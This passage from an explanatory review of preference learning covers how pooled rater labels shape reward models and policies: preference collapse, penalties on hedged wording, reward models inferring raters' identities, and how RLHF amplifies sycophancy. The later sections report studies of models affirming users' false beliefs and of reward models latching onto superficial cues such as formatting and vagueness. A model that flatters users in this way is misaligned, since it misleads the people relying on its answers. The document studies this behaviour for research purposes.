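For the single drinker, both favourites deserve much higher scores than lukewarm coffee. For the pair, hot beats lukewarm only 57% of the time, because the hot-coffee drinker nearly always chooses hot and the iced-coffee drinker always chooses lukewarm. A Bradley-Terry model represents these two strong, opposite preferences as one person's slight preference for hot, so lukewarm coffee scores close to hot.

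The rest of the temperature scale then has the same effect as the weak answer. Three quarters of the scale lies outside the range between the two favourites, and both raters prefer lukewarm coffee to scalding or frozen coffee. Against random cups, lukewarm coffee at 0 wins about 76% of the time with these settings, the hot drinker's favourite wins about 75% and the iced drinker's about 69%. The best cup, at roughly 1.2, wins 78% of the time, and it is on the warm side because the hot-coffee drinker does more of the rating. If the program had served only the two favourites and the midpoint, hot coffee would have won, as the firm yes does among three answers.

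Dumoulin and colleagues repeated the test with text. They trained three language models on a standard collection of sentences: one on sentences of up to about 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), one on sentences of at most 20, and one on sentences of 30 to 50. The short-sentence and long-sentence models served as raters. Medium length was second best for both. The short-sentence rater chose a medium sentence over a long one 98% of the time, and the long-sentence rater chose a medium sentence over a short one 75% of the time.

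The general model wrote about 33,000 pairs of sentences, which the researchers labelled in two ways. For one dataset, they tossed a coin to choose which of the two raters judged each pair. For the other, they used a single rater whose taste was an equal blend of both. The general model wrote many medium-length sentences after training on the first dataset, but mostly short and long ones after training on the second. Its earlier training on sentences of every length could explain some of the medium-length output but not the difference between the two results, because the datasets drew on the same tastes and differed only in whether one rater or two held them.

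This demonstrates the mechanism clearly, though a program simulated every rater. Temperature and length have natural midpoints, but the Malaysian question has one only if the starting model writes something like "keep the privileges but tie them to income" and both camps prefer that to the other side's answer. A model's drift towards medium length also doesn't prove that the raters' values conflict. If the instructions asked for a "summary" and some raters took that to mean a sentence while others expected a page, the pooled labels would also favour a paragraph.

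In the coffee case, the researchers recovered both tastes by fitting a model with two hidden raters, without knowing who had made each choice. They had to know in advance how many kinds of rater there were, and the same approach failed on the sentences.

### What the policy step adds

A reward model that puts hot coffee barely ahead of lukewarm needn't produce a policy that serves both. Training multiplies the starting odds by exp(gap / β), so for two answers that start out equally likely,

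odds of the majority's answer = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With a 60/40 split and a β of 0.1, the odds in favour of the majority's answer are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives that answer about 98% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove a version of this formula in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and say that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1.

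| Split among raters | Majority's answer, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

In the ideal case that the formula describes, amplification favours the answer with the highest score, which needn't be the majority's. In the three-answer example with 60% of raters in the yes camp, the fitted scores put the firm yes 0.27 above the balanced answer. With a β of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy would give the firm yes about 93% of the time. Adding the weak answer to the comparisons, with the same raters, puts the balanced answer ahead by 0.22, and the policy would then give that about 90% of the time. The gap between the two scores moves by about half a point, and the policy step turns that into a near-complete switch from one answer to the other.

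In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which training nearly erases a minority's preferences. They attribute it to a different part of the formula, the starting model, whose probabilities are never even. They set β to 1, at which an even start would reproduce the raters' shares exactly. Suppose the starting model writes the minority's answer 99 times for every time it writes the majority's. After training on a 60/40 split, the policy gives the majority's answer only 1.5% of the time with β at 1, and only 37% of the time with β at 0.1. A lopsided start can therefore suppress a majority's answer as easily as a minority's. The same would happen with a reward model that matched the raters' shares perfectly, so a narrower pool would not prevent it.

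Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, were before preference training by comparing the probabilities of two answers to each prompt. One answer was very often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's predictions were much closer to even. The researchers suggest that length explains some of this, since every added word makes a particular text less probable. If so, the measurement is a poor guide to a model's opinions. Any particular long defence of the Bumiputera privileges has a tiny probability, yet a model might defend them in half its answers, using different words each time.

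Slocum and colleagues used DPO to train Mistral-7B on Anthropic's public comparisons. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member, the trained model kept using the same name for the doctor and the same relationship to the patient. This is good evidence that preference training narrows a model's output, but presumably no rater had firm views about the doctor's name. The model lost variety that people were indifferent to, which is a lesser loss than losing a minority's considered position.

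The evidence about opinions is less direct. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Wang and colleagues that models trained with the usual drift penalty can end up expressing only a limited range of political views. One-sided opinions could come from a majority among the raters or from a bias the starting model already had, and counting the trained model's opinions can't distinguish these causes. To show that training had amplified a majority, an experimenter would need to know how the raters split on a question and how often the model took each side before and after training.

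Amplifying the majority's preference can help when the disagreement comes from rater error. Slocum and colleagues put the rate of disagreement between raters in Anthropic's comparisons at 37% and note that much of it may be random error. If 80% of raters prefer the correct answer to a sum and 20% click the wrong one by accident, a policy that gives the correct answer 99.9999% of the time improves on the labels. When they made their own method preserve more of the raters' variation, output quality eventually fell, and they suspect that label noise was one reason.

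### Whether a compromise is a fault

The Malaysian example shows why someone might prefer a compromise answer from a model that talks to a whole country. An answer firmly in favour of the privileges pleases about half of the people who ask and annoys the other half. An answer in favour of keeping them but tying them to income might leave nearly everyone fairly content.

Halpern and colleagues compare a compromise answer that gives everybody a utility of 2 with an answer that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together, is higher for the compromise, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. It would still be higher if the compromise were worth only 1.8 to each person, although the compromise would then have the lower average. Anyone who thinks that a loss to the worse-off half should count for more than an equal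 gain to the better-off half has reason to welcome a rule that leans towards compromise.

A compromise can leave everyone worse off than taking turns would, as it did for the two coffee drinkers. Whether a compromise is worth having depends on how much people value it, which comparisons don't record. Suppose each camp values its own firm answer at 1, the opposing one at 0 and the balanced answer at c. If 60% of people favour yes and 40% favour no, the firm yes has an average value of 0.6 and the balanced answer has an average value of c. The balanced answer is clearly better if c is 0.8 and clearly worse if c is 0.1, but its Borda count in the four-answer example is 2/3 either way. The objection to pooling is therefore that it favours good and bad compromises equally.

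A country has to settle on one law about the privileges, but a chatbot writes a new reply for each person, so it need not give everyone the same answer. Slocum and colleagues suggest that a model might ideally reflect the range of views in the population, so that a 60/40 split among people produced a 60/40 split among answers. On the utilities above, this would average 0.52, less than the 0.6 from always giving the firm yes, though the minority would get 0.4 instead of nothing. A person who asked only once would also get a firm opinion chosen at random. Matching the answer to the person would score highest on these utilities, but they leave out a concern raised by Halpern and colleagues, that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

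All of this assumes that raters disagree because their values conflict. If they disagree because some of them made mistakes, the majority's answer is the best available guess, and an answer halfway between a correct sum and an incorrect one is still incorrect. If they disagree because the prompt was ambiguous, as with the request to act as a database server, a compromise between the two readings may suit nobody.

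## Whether reward models register disagreement or reward hedged answers

The suspicion that pooled labels teach a model to hedge combines two claims. The first is that when raters disagree about which of two answers is better, the reward model may give both nearly the same score. The second is that the reward model may give a high score to an answer that avoids commitment.

A reward model could register disagreement without rewarding hedged answers, or the reverse. If it gave answers A and B on the Bumiputera privileges equal scores, training would not change the policy's odds of giving A rather than B, and A would still be an unreserved argument for the privileges. A hedged answer is a separate text, and the reward model could score it far above both.

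### How reward models score divided pairs

Testing the first claim requires several labels on the same pair. Until 2024, public preference datasets either had one rater per pair or merged the labels before release. Zhang and colleagues released the individual labels behind two datasets, with help from the datasets' creators. In MultiPref, four raters compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs and marked one as slightly or significantly better, or marked a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so the raters appeared to agree more than they did.

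Zhang and colleagues called a pair divided if raters disagreed about which answer was better, ignoring cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. Raters divided on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. From samples of these, the researchers identified ten causes in four classes:

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
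| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
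| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. Three of the researchers also independently sorted 50 more pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate, at nearly 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers conclude that individual taste or different readings of the prompt influence more than 75% of the disagreements, so it is a mistake to treat dissent as noise. Disagreements over style mostly count as value conflict, and those over underspecified tasks as unclear instructions. Disagreements in the errors class may include label noise, since one rater may catch an invented fact that another misses. But the researchers inferred these causes from the texts and had no repeated judgments from the same rater to check them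 against.

Most of this disagreement is also much milder than a dispute over ethnic privileges. Only the disagreements over refusals come close to involving contested values, and nearly all of those are in MultiPref, which takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The taxonomy is good evidence that raters' tastes conflict, but it shows little about how often their political views do.

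To test how reward models score pairs of answers that raters disagreed on, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models based on Llama-3-8B. They trained one version on the majority label for each pair and the other on every rater's label. For about 500 unseen pairs from each dataset, they recorded the model's predicted probability that its higher-scoring answer would be preferred.

| Unseen pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
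|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Raters divided | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Divided, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The reward models were about as decisive on divided pairs as on agreed ones. HelpSteer2 shows a small difference in the expected direction, but it shrinks where both sides felt strongly. Some groups contain only about 70 pairs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

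#### Why the score-gap formula fails here

By the formula ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of votes for the preferred response, a unanimous pair should have a very wide score gap, a 3–1 split a gap of 1.1 and a 2–2 split none. For the version trained on majority labels, taking the majority turns a 3–1 split into a unanimous vote before training, so the formula predicts the same very wide gap for both.

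The version trained on all labels predicts 66% on divided MultiPref pairs, a reasonable average for a mixture of 3–1 and 2–2 splits. Its 67% on agreed pairs looks wrong, because the formula gives something near 100% for them. Zhang and colleagues describe the failure as picking a side when people disagree, which fits the majority-label version well. Keeping every label lowered the other version's confidence on all pairs, rather than on contested pairs in particular.

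A likely reason is that the formula assumes the pair has many labels and the reward model can fit them exactly. On a new pair, the reward model has to predict raters' preferences from the text. In a set of 100 prompts, each with a long answer and a short one, raters might all prefer the long answer on half the prompts and split evenly on the rest. The long answer would then get 75% of the labels overall. A reward model that can't tell the two halves apart will predict 75% for every pair, with a gap of 1.1. That prediction matches the average but is misleading for every pair, because the gap should be very wide on one half and zero on the other.

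Having one score per answer makes this worse, since moving A and B closer together also changes how each compares with every other answer.

Zhang and colleagues found that a small gap did not predict that raters would divide. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen pair that divided raters has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair they agreed on. Guessing would score 0.5. The all-label models scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, and two larger public reward models, from Skywork and Nvidia, scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. Yet all of these models picked the answer that raters preferred about two times in three, so a benchmark that counts only correct picks would miss the problem. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a model predicts the majority's label on a 60/40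 item with complete confidence. Its calibration error against the majority's label is zero, even though its prediction leaves out the 40% of raters who disagreed.

The text contains some clues about disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict both an average score and a spread for each answer, the AUROC for identifying contested pairs rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in picking the preferred answer. A model that predicted how raters would distribute their scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) similarly reports that another model's score distributions had several peaks more often on examples where people disagreed more. An AUROC of 0.65 is still too low to identify contested pairs reliably.

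#### A margin for agreement

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to fix the single score. In *Beyond the Binary*, they first tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on 150 pairs of answers. For each pair, three people estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each answer. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on the 44 pairs whose prompts had a single correct answer, but at only 0.57 on the 106 whose prompts allowed several. In one example, the model gave "fall" an 85% chance of beating "summer" as the best season.

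Collecting more human labels for old datasets would have cost too much, so they asked a language model, Llama-3 70B, to judge each training pair ten times. If k of n judgments favour the first answer, the pair gets a margin

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 vote gives 0.6, and a 5–5 vote gives 0. The margin then enters the loss:

Loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer) − m)

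The chosen answer now has to lead by an extra m points to get the same low loss. When the gap between the two scores is 1, the gradient that widens it has a size of 0.5 on a unanimous pair but only 0.27 on an evenly split one. The method therefore widens the gap faster on pairs where people agree. It doesn't push the scores of a contested pair together, and a single human label on such a pair still pushes them apart.

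The correlation on prompts with several good answers rose from 0.57 to 0.63, and on the 34 such pairs from datasets outside the training data it rose from 0.25 to 0.38. It hardly changed on prompts with one correct answer. These are modest gains on a small test, and the targets were three people's guesses about a population. The ten judgments also came from one language model, and how much they vary may differ from how much people disagree. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge mixed evidence on whether language models can imitate the variety of human judgments.

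### How reward models score non-committal wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" lowered scores from the same OpenAssistant reward model, which suggests that reward models do not favor hedged answers in general. The model scored replies to questions about the capitals of countries, written using 30 common phrasings. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and expressions of doubt averaged −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful wording would mean that a rater picks the plain one 99.7% of the time.

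The raters behind that reward model showed a much weaker tendency. In its training datasets, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. When one text expressed doubt and the other was plain, raters preferred the doubtful text 9% less often. Some of this small difference may come from content, because poor answers are more likely to sound unsure. So the reward model seems to have turned raters' slight preference against doubt into a heavy penalty. The penalty may have affected the policies too, since versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while the models they started from used more expressions of doubt.

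That reward model is old, but newer ones behave similarly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested it and four stronger reward models, one of which ranked first on a standard benchmark at the time. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions. All five models scored unhedged wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

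Fein and colleagues also removed much of the penalty without retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and subtracted it before the model computed its score. Accuracy on the benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The adjusted models scored plain wording higher on questions they ranked correctly and hedged wording higher on questions they got wrong, which is roughly what a user would want. The large effect of removing a single direction suggests that the reward models had learned a crude penalty for certain phrases, largely separate from how they evaluated the answer.

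#### Vague answers

The main evidence on the other side comes from a study of vagueness. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models overvalue five features of text, including vagueness. For each of 100 questions about research on language technology, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to touch on many topics without going into any of them, then rewrite that version to be specific at roughly the same length. They compared the two rewrites so that traces of rewriting wouldn't affect the result.

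Four reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time and contradicted the majority of three human judges on more than half of the pairs. The researchers served as the judges because the questions needed expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims are harder to prove wrong, so raters may have penalised them less in the training data.

The study's vague answers make many broad claims without expressing doubt, so they are not neutral. In the printed example, the vague answer arranges its claims under short labels, while the specific answer uses ordinary paragraphs. Reward models in the same study preferred answers with more structure 89.5% of the time, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for lists.

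Conflict among raters is also unlikely to explain the preference on these questions. The three judges agreed more about vagueness than about any of the other four features. Across all five features, reward models' choices correlated positively with the feature (0.36 on average), while people's choices correlated slightly negatively (−0.12). The researchers also reversed the preference without changing the raters' original labels, by adding 1,000 artificial pairs in which a vague answer lost. The reward models then chose vague answers about 30 percentage points less often.

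#### Refusals and questions in return

A chatbot can also avoid committing to an answer by refusing, or by asking the user what she meant. Zhang and colleagues studied how a language model acting as a judge treats such responses. Developers use such judges to compare chatbots and sometimes to label training data, so the judges' preferences can influence a policy much as a reward model's do. The results below come from pairs of responses on which human raters disagreed. The first row compares responses that comply with ones that refuse, and the other rows compare two refusals, only one of which has the listed feature.

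| Feature | Judge preferred the answer with it | Judge preferred the other answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with the request | 68% | 18% | 13% |
| Encourages the user to seek professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Offers some other solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Criticises the request | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| States a complete inability to comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

On ambiguous prompts, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings, and 6.94 to answers that asked for clarification. It penalised flat refusals and requests for clarification, but not answers that covered more than one possibility. The preference for vague answers fits the same pattern, since they also cover many possibilities.

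If this holds for political questions, a reply that set out both camps' arguments on the Bumiputera privileges might score well, while one that declined to take sides might score badly. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the studies of wording compared a balanced answer on a contested political topic with one that took a side. Their questions were about capitals, mathematics, research or unsafe requests. Unlike saying "I'm not sure" about the capital of Mauritania, writing that opinions differ on the Malaysian dispute doesn't necessarily show a lack of knowledge.

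### Whether disagreement causes hedging

None of these studies tested whether disagreement among raters leads to hedged answers, which would require varying the disagreement and then measuring hedging. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement, but not whether it led reward models to favour non-committal wording. The studies of uncertain and vague wording measured reward models' preferences without changing who had rated the training data.

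The closest thing to a test is a remark in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the training of a family of public reward models. In early experiments, its developers found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial cues such as text formatting. They give no figures for this and don't mention hedging. The effect makes sense, though, because if half the raters reward an argument and the other half punish it, their labels cancel out and the preferences they share decide the score.

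Whether conflict among raters helps or hurts hedged answers depends on what the opposed raters share. If both camps dislike phrases like "I'm not sure", more conflict over content would give that dislike more influence, and hedged answers would do worse. But if each camp dislikes the other's view more than it dislikes hedging, a hedged answer gains in the same way as a compromise answer. In the earlier example, with 60% of raters in one camp, the balanced answer led by only 0.22 after a weak rival was added to the comparisons. Zhou and colleagues measured a penalty of 5.89. The two figures come from very different settings, but if even a twentieth of that penalty carried over to political questions, it would cancel the lead.

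Chatbots can also learn to hedge when raters agree. If raters are instructed to prefer balanced answers on political topics, those who follow the instructions will all choose the hedged answer, and the reward model will correctly give it a high score. Raters with similar political views would produce the same result under those instructions.

Developers can also impose caution directly. Zhang and colleagues note that developers instruct many systems, including Claude and GPT models, not to commit to one reading of an ambiguous prompt, and that some follow a fixed policy such as refusing whenever any user would want a refusal. Under such a policy, disagreement among people does lead to more cautious answers, but because of the developer's decision rather than anything the reward model learned from contradictory labels. An evasive reply about the Bumiputera privileges is therefore weak evidence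 about pooling unless one knows the guidelines and safety rules behind it.

An experiment could separate these causes by training three reward models on the same prompts and answers, with the same instructions to raters. The first would learn from one camp's labels and the second from both camps' labels. The third would learn from the first camp's labels, with enough of them reversed at random to match the amount of contradiction in the second model's labels. All three would then score firm and hedged answers to new contested questions. The ranking of the answers matters more than the gaps between their scores, because contradictory labels of any kind tend to shrink those gaps. If only the second model ranked hedged answers higher than the first model did, value conflict would be the likely cause. If the third did too, label noise would be enough to produce the effect.

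## When the reward model learns to recognise the rater

A pooled reward model has no record of who rated each pair, but the text of the pair can contain clues. If East Malaysian raters write their own prompts, their questions about the Bumiputera privileges may mention Kuching or Kota Kinabalu more often than other raters' do. East Malaysians lean towards equal treatment, so a reward model that scores the answer favouring equal treatment higher when those cities come up will predict the labels better than one that ignores them. Such a model has learned to use the city names as a clue to who rated the pair.

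### How a clue lowers the loss

The best prediction of a label adds up what each possible rater would do, weighted by the chance that she is the one judging:

P(A preferred, given the text) = sum over raters of P(this rater is judging, given the text) × P(this rater prefers A)

If the text holds no clue about who rated it, the reward model weights each rater by her share of all the labels, so its prediction is the pooled vote share. A clue shifts weight from some raters to others.

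Suppose that two groups do half the rating each, and that the first always prefers A and the second always prefers B. Without a clue, the best prediction is 0.5 for every pair, and the average loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Now suppose that the wording of the prompt points to the right group 90% of the time. The reward model can predict a 0.9 chance of A when the wording points to the first group and a 0.1 chance when it points to the second. The average loss falls to

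−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33

The score gap used to be 0 on every prompt. It is now 2.2 in A's favour on half the prompts and 2.2 in B's favour on the rest.

A clue about the rater in the prompt helps the reward model predict the rater's choice only if it changes the gap between the two answers' scores. A dialect word that raised both scores by three points would not change any prediction. The model has to learn combinations, such as a dialect in the prompt with a political position in the answer, which it can do because it reads the prompt and answer together.

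The reduction in loss depends on how reliable the clue is and how far the groups' tastes differ. The table gives the lowest average loss for two groups of equal size.

| Share of each group preferring A | No clue | Clue right 60% of the time | Clue right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.325 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.693 | 0.686 | 0.573 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.693 | 0.692 | 0.680 |

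Where the clue is weak or the tastes differ only mildly, recognising the rater reduces the loss so little that the reward model may never learn to do it. The reduction also depends on the balance of the pool. If 95% of the labels came from the first group, the 90% clue would cut the loss only from 0.20 to 0.12. Even when the wording pointed to the second group, the rater would belong to the first group 68% of the time, so the reward model would go on favouring A. Recognising the rater therefore reduces the loss more in a broad pool than in a narrow one.

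Value conflict gives the reward model an incentive to recognise the rater, and unclear instructions can too. If one team of raters takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean supportive, and the teams work on different topics, the topic predicts which meaning the raters used. Random slips are different, because knowing who made a slip doesn't help predict which way it went. At most, a reward model that recognised a careless rater could be less confident about her labels.

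The policy step then enlarges the effect. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 2.2 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 3.5 billion. Nearly everyone whose wording points to the first group gets answer A, including the one in ten who actually belongs to the other group.

### Where the clues come from

A reward model can learn to recognise the rater most directly when raters write their own prompts. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people do. Their expertise affects both which text they judge and how they judge it. A reward model trained on such data can't easily distinguish jargon that suits the question from jargon that suits the person who asked it.

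Dialect, language and choice of topic can all identify a rater's background. A stated opinion is an even stronger clue, because someone who writes "I think the privileges are unfair, what do you say?" reveals what kind of answer she prefers before she sees any.

The way a developer organises the rating work can also leave clues. In Anthropic's public dataset, the prompts in the helpfulness batch differ noticeably from those in the harmlessness batch. A reward model can learn that a request for help with a burglary belongs to the harmlessness batch, where raters preferred caution. This shortcut does roughly what the developer wanted, but it fails when a dangerous request looks like an ordinary one.

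If a developer collects the prompts first and then assigns them to raters at random, every rater is equally likely to judge each text, so the reward model cannot use the text to infer who is judging. The same is true if every rater judges every text. Fully random assignment is not always practical, since a prompt in Malay has to go to somebody who reads Malay. A reward model trained on randomly assigned prompts might still favour different answers for different users, because raters may think that a child and a doctor should get different replies. Those differences would reflect the raters' judgment about users and would not require the model to infer who the raters were.

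### Whether reward models do this

A direct test would train a pooled reward model on labels from known raters, then check whether it had inferred the raters from the text and whether this affected its scores. No published experiment appears to have done this. The evidence comes from related tasks and from how reward models' scores change in response to signs of identity.

#### Recognising people from what they write

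Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, gave an early demonstration that a model can learn to recognise who wrote its training data. They trained the language model BERT on three datasets of language exercises written by crowdworkers. In one experiment, they added a code to each exercise identifying its writer. In another, repeated five times, they held out all the exercises by five less productive workers and compared BERT's accuracy on these with its accuracy on a random sample of the same size.

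| Dataset | Workers | Accuracy without worker codes | Accuracy with them | Change on unseen workers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −12 to −23 |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −10 to +7 |
| MNLI | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −5 to +3 |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance, but the other two gains are statistically significant. BERT could also identify writers from their text alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 at recognising the five most productive CommonsenseQA workers, but below 0.5 for the top five on MNLI, the largest dataset.

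In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, models struggled with exercises from unseen workers mostly because the writer was unfamiliar, rather than because those workers wrote harder exercises. Geva and colleagues tested this by holding out one productive worker at a time, then moving a small part of that worker's exercises into the training set. Accuracy on the remaining exercises rose by 10 to 20 points in these two datasets but barely changed in MNLI.

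Preference data offers fewer clues to who the rater is. In Geva and colleagues' study, workers wrote the questions and often the wrong options, so their habits ran through the whole text. A rater usually judges answers written by a language model, and contributes only a choice between them and perhaps a prompt. The study's tasks also had correct answers, so the model exploited writing habits that happened to go with the right label, whereas a reward model that recognises raters would exploit their tastes. The study shows that a model can recognise people from text and perform better as a result, but how much of that gain carries over to reward models is unknown.

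#### Tying the prompt to the rater's aim

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar came closest to a direct test. They used a version of Anthropic's dataset in which every pair had one label for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, some of them synthetic. They imagined two groups of raters, one that cared about helpfulness and one that cared about harmlessness, and varied how often raters judged the type of prompt that matched their aim. At 100%, helpfulness raters saw only helpfulness prompts, while at 50%, the type of prompt was unrelated to the rater's aim. They then tested the reward model on both matched and mismatched pairs.

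| Training pairs in which prompt type matched the rater's aim | Accuracy on matched pairs | Accuracy on mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 58.4% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% |

As the match between prompt type and the rater's aim tightened, the reward model became more accurate on familiar combinations and less accurate on mismatched ones, where guessing would score 50%. It had come to treat the type of prompt as part of what the rater wanted. A modified design, trained to discard text features that predicted the rater's aim, raised accuracy on mismatched pairs from 55.9% to 58.9% when the match was 90%. It didn't help at 100%, where the data contain no examples that could separate prompt type from aim.

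These reward models also received the rater's aim as an input, so they were not pooled. A pooled reward model would have to infer the aim from the text or do without it, which ought to make it more likely to learn to recognise the rater, but the experiment didn't include one. The conflict was between two sets of instructions, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' work on the same dataset.

#### Reactions to signs of identity

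Reward models respond to statements of identity. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on posts from a legal-advice forum, using upvotes as the measure of preference. When they added "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of copies of the same answer, the copy with "I am a woman." scored higher about 90% of the time. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points when the better of two answers had the male prefix and the worse one had the female prefix. Seven different underlying models showed similar bias, which suggests that the training data caused it.

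However, the prefixes described whoever was answering, not the rater, whom the reward model would need clues about to learn a rater-detecting shortcut. Answers with either prefix also beat the same answers without one more than 90% of the time, so the reward model may have scored them higher partly because they had a personal opening.

Dialect gives a better comparison, because it can appear in the prompt. If reward models inferred a rater's background from her dialect and assumed she preferred answers in it, they should score answers in African American Language higher when the prompt is also in African American Language. But *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models scored mainstream English answers higher even when the prompt was in African American Language. This is evidence against simple matching of style, but weaker evidence about whether reward models match a rater's opinions.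 A reward model could learn to match a dialect only if enough of its raters used that dialect and preferred it in replies.

The penalty also varies by task. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared scores for texts with the same meaning in standard American English and in African American English. Most of the reward models reacted to dialect, and every one of them preferred the standard version on some tasks and the African American English version on others. Different groups of raters working on different topics could produce such reversals, but so could many chance effects of training.

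Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, told reward models which group's preferences to follow on controversial topics. The models matched several demographic groups' opinions poorly, and naming the group was not enough to correct this. If they had learned each group's opinions accurately and only needed to be told which to apply, the instruction should have worked better.

### From the rater's taste to the user's

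Suppose the reward model does learn the shortcut of associating certain prompts with certain raters. After training, users write the prompts, and a user who writes like the first group of raters gets the answer that group preferred. If raters often state their opinions in their prompts and prefer answers that share them, the single rule of agreeing with whatever view the prompt expresses fits the labels on every topic. A model that followed this rule would also endorse a user's false belief about medicine.

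Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning a tendency to affirm what the user believes even when it is wrong. It can arise without the reward model recognising raters. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) start from a pool of raters who tend to favour agreement with whoever is asking. The reward model learns to score agreeing answers higher, and training the policy increases the bias. A narrow pool of raters with this bias would be enough to produce sycophancy. They proved that, under light optimisation, sycophancy rises if, among the answers the starting model would write, those that agree have a higher average reward than those that correct the user. If the starting model almost never agrees with a given falsehood, training has little to amplify.

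The two explanations for sycophancy are hard to separate when raters judge replies to their own prompts. A rater who likes to see users affirmed and a rater who likes her own opinions will both choose the answer that agrees with the prompt. If the prompt came from a stranger with opposing views, the first rater would choose the answer that agrees with the stranger, and the second would choose the one that agrees with herself. Assigning prompts to raters at random therefore removes the second source of sycophancy but not the first.

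Rewards from a language model acting as judge can produce sycophancy without a human rater. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on rewards from a judge with written criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies on average when the criteria emphasised a value, and in 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to show the effect, so we can infer little about ordinary training from the size of the difference.

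#### Agreement in three preference datasets

If more varied raters led to more flattery, we might expect labels from a varied pool to favour agreement more strongly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three datasets in the first part of their study. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the claims in the user's message, from strong challenge to explicit validation. In tests, its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched people's about 92% of the time.

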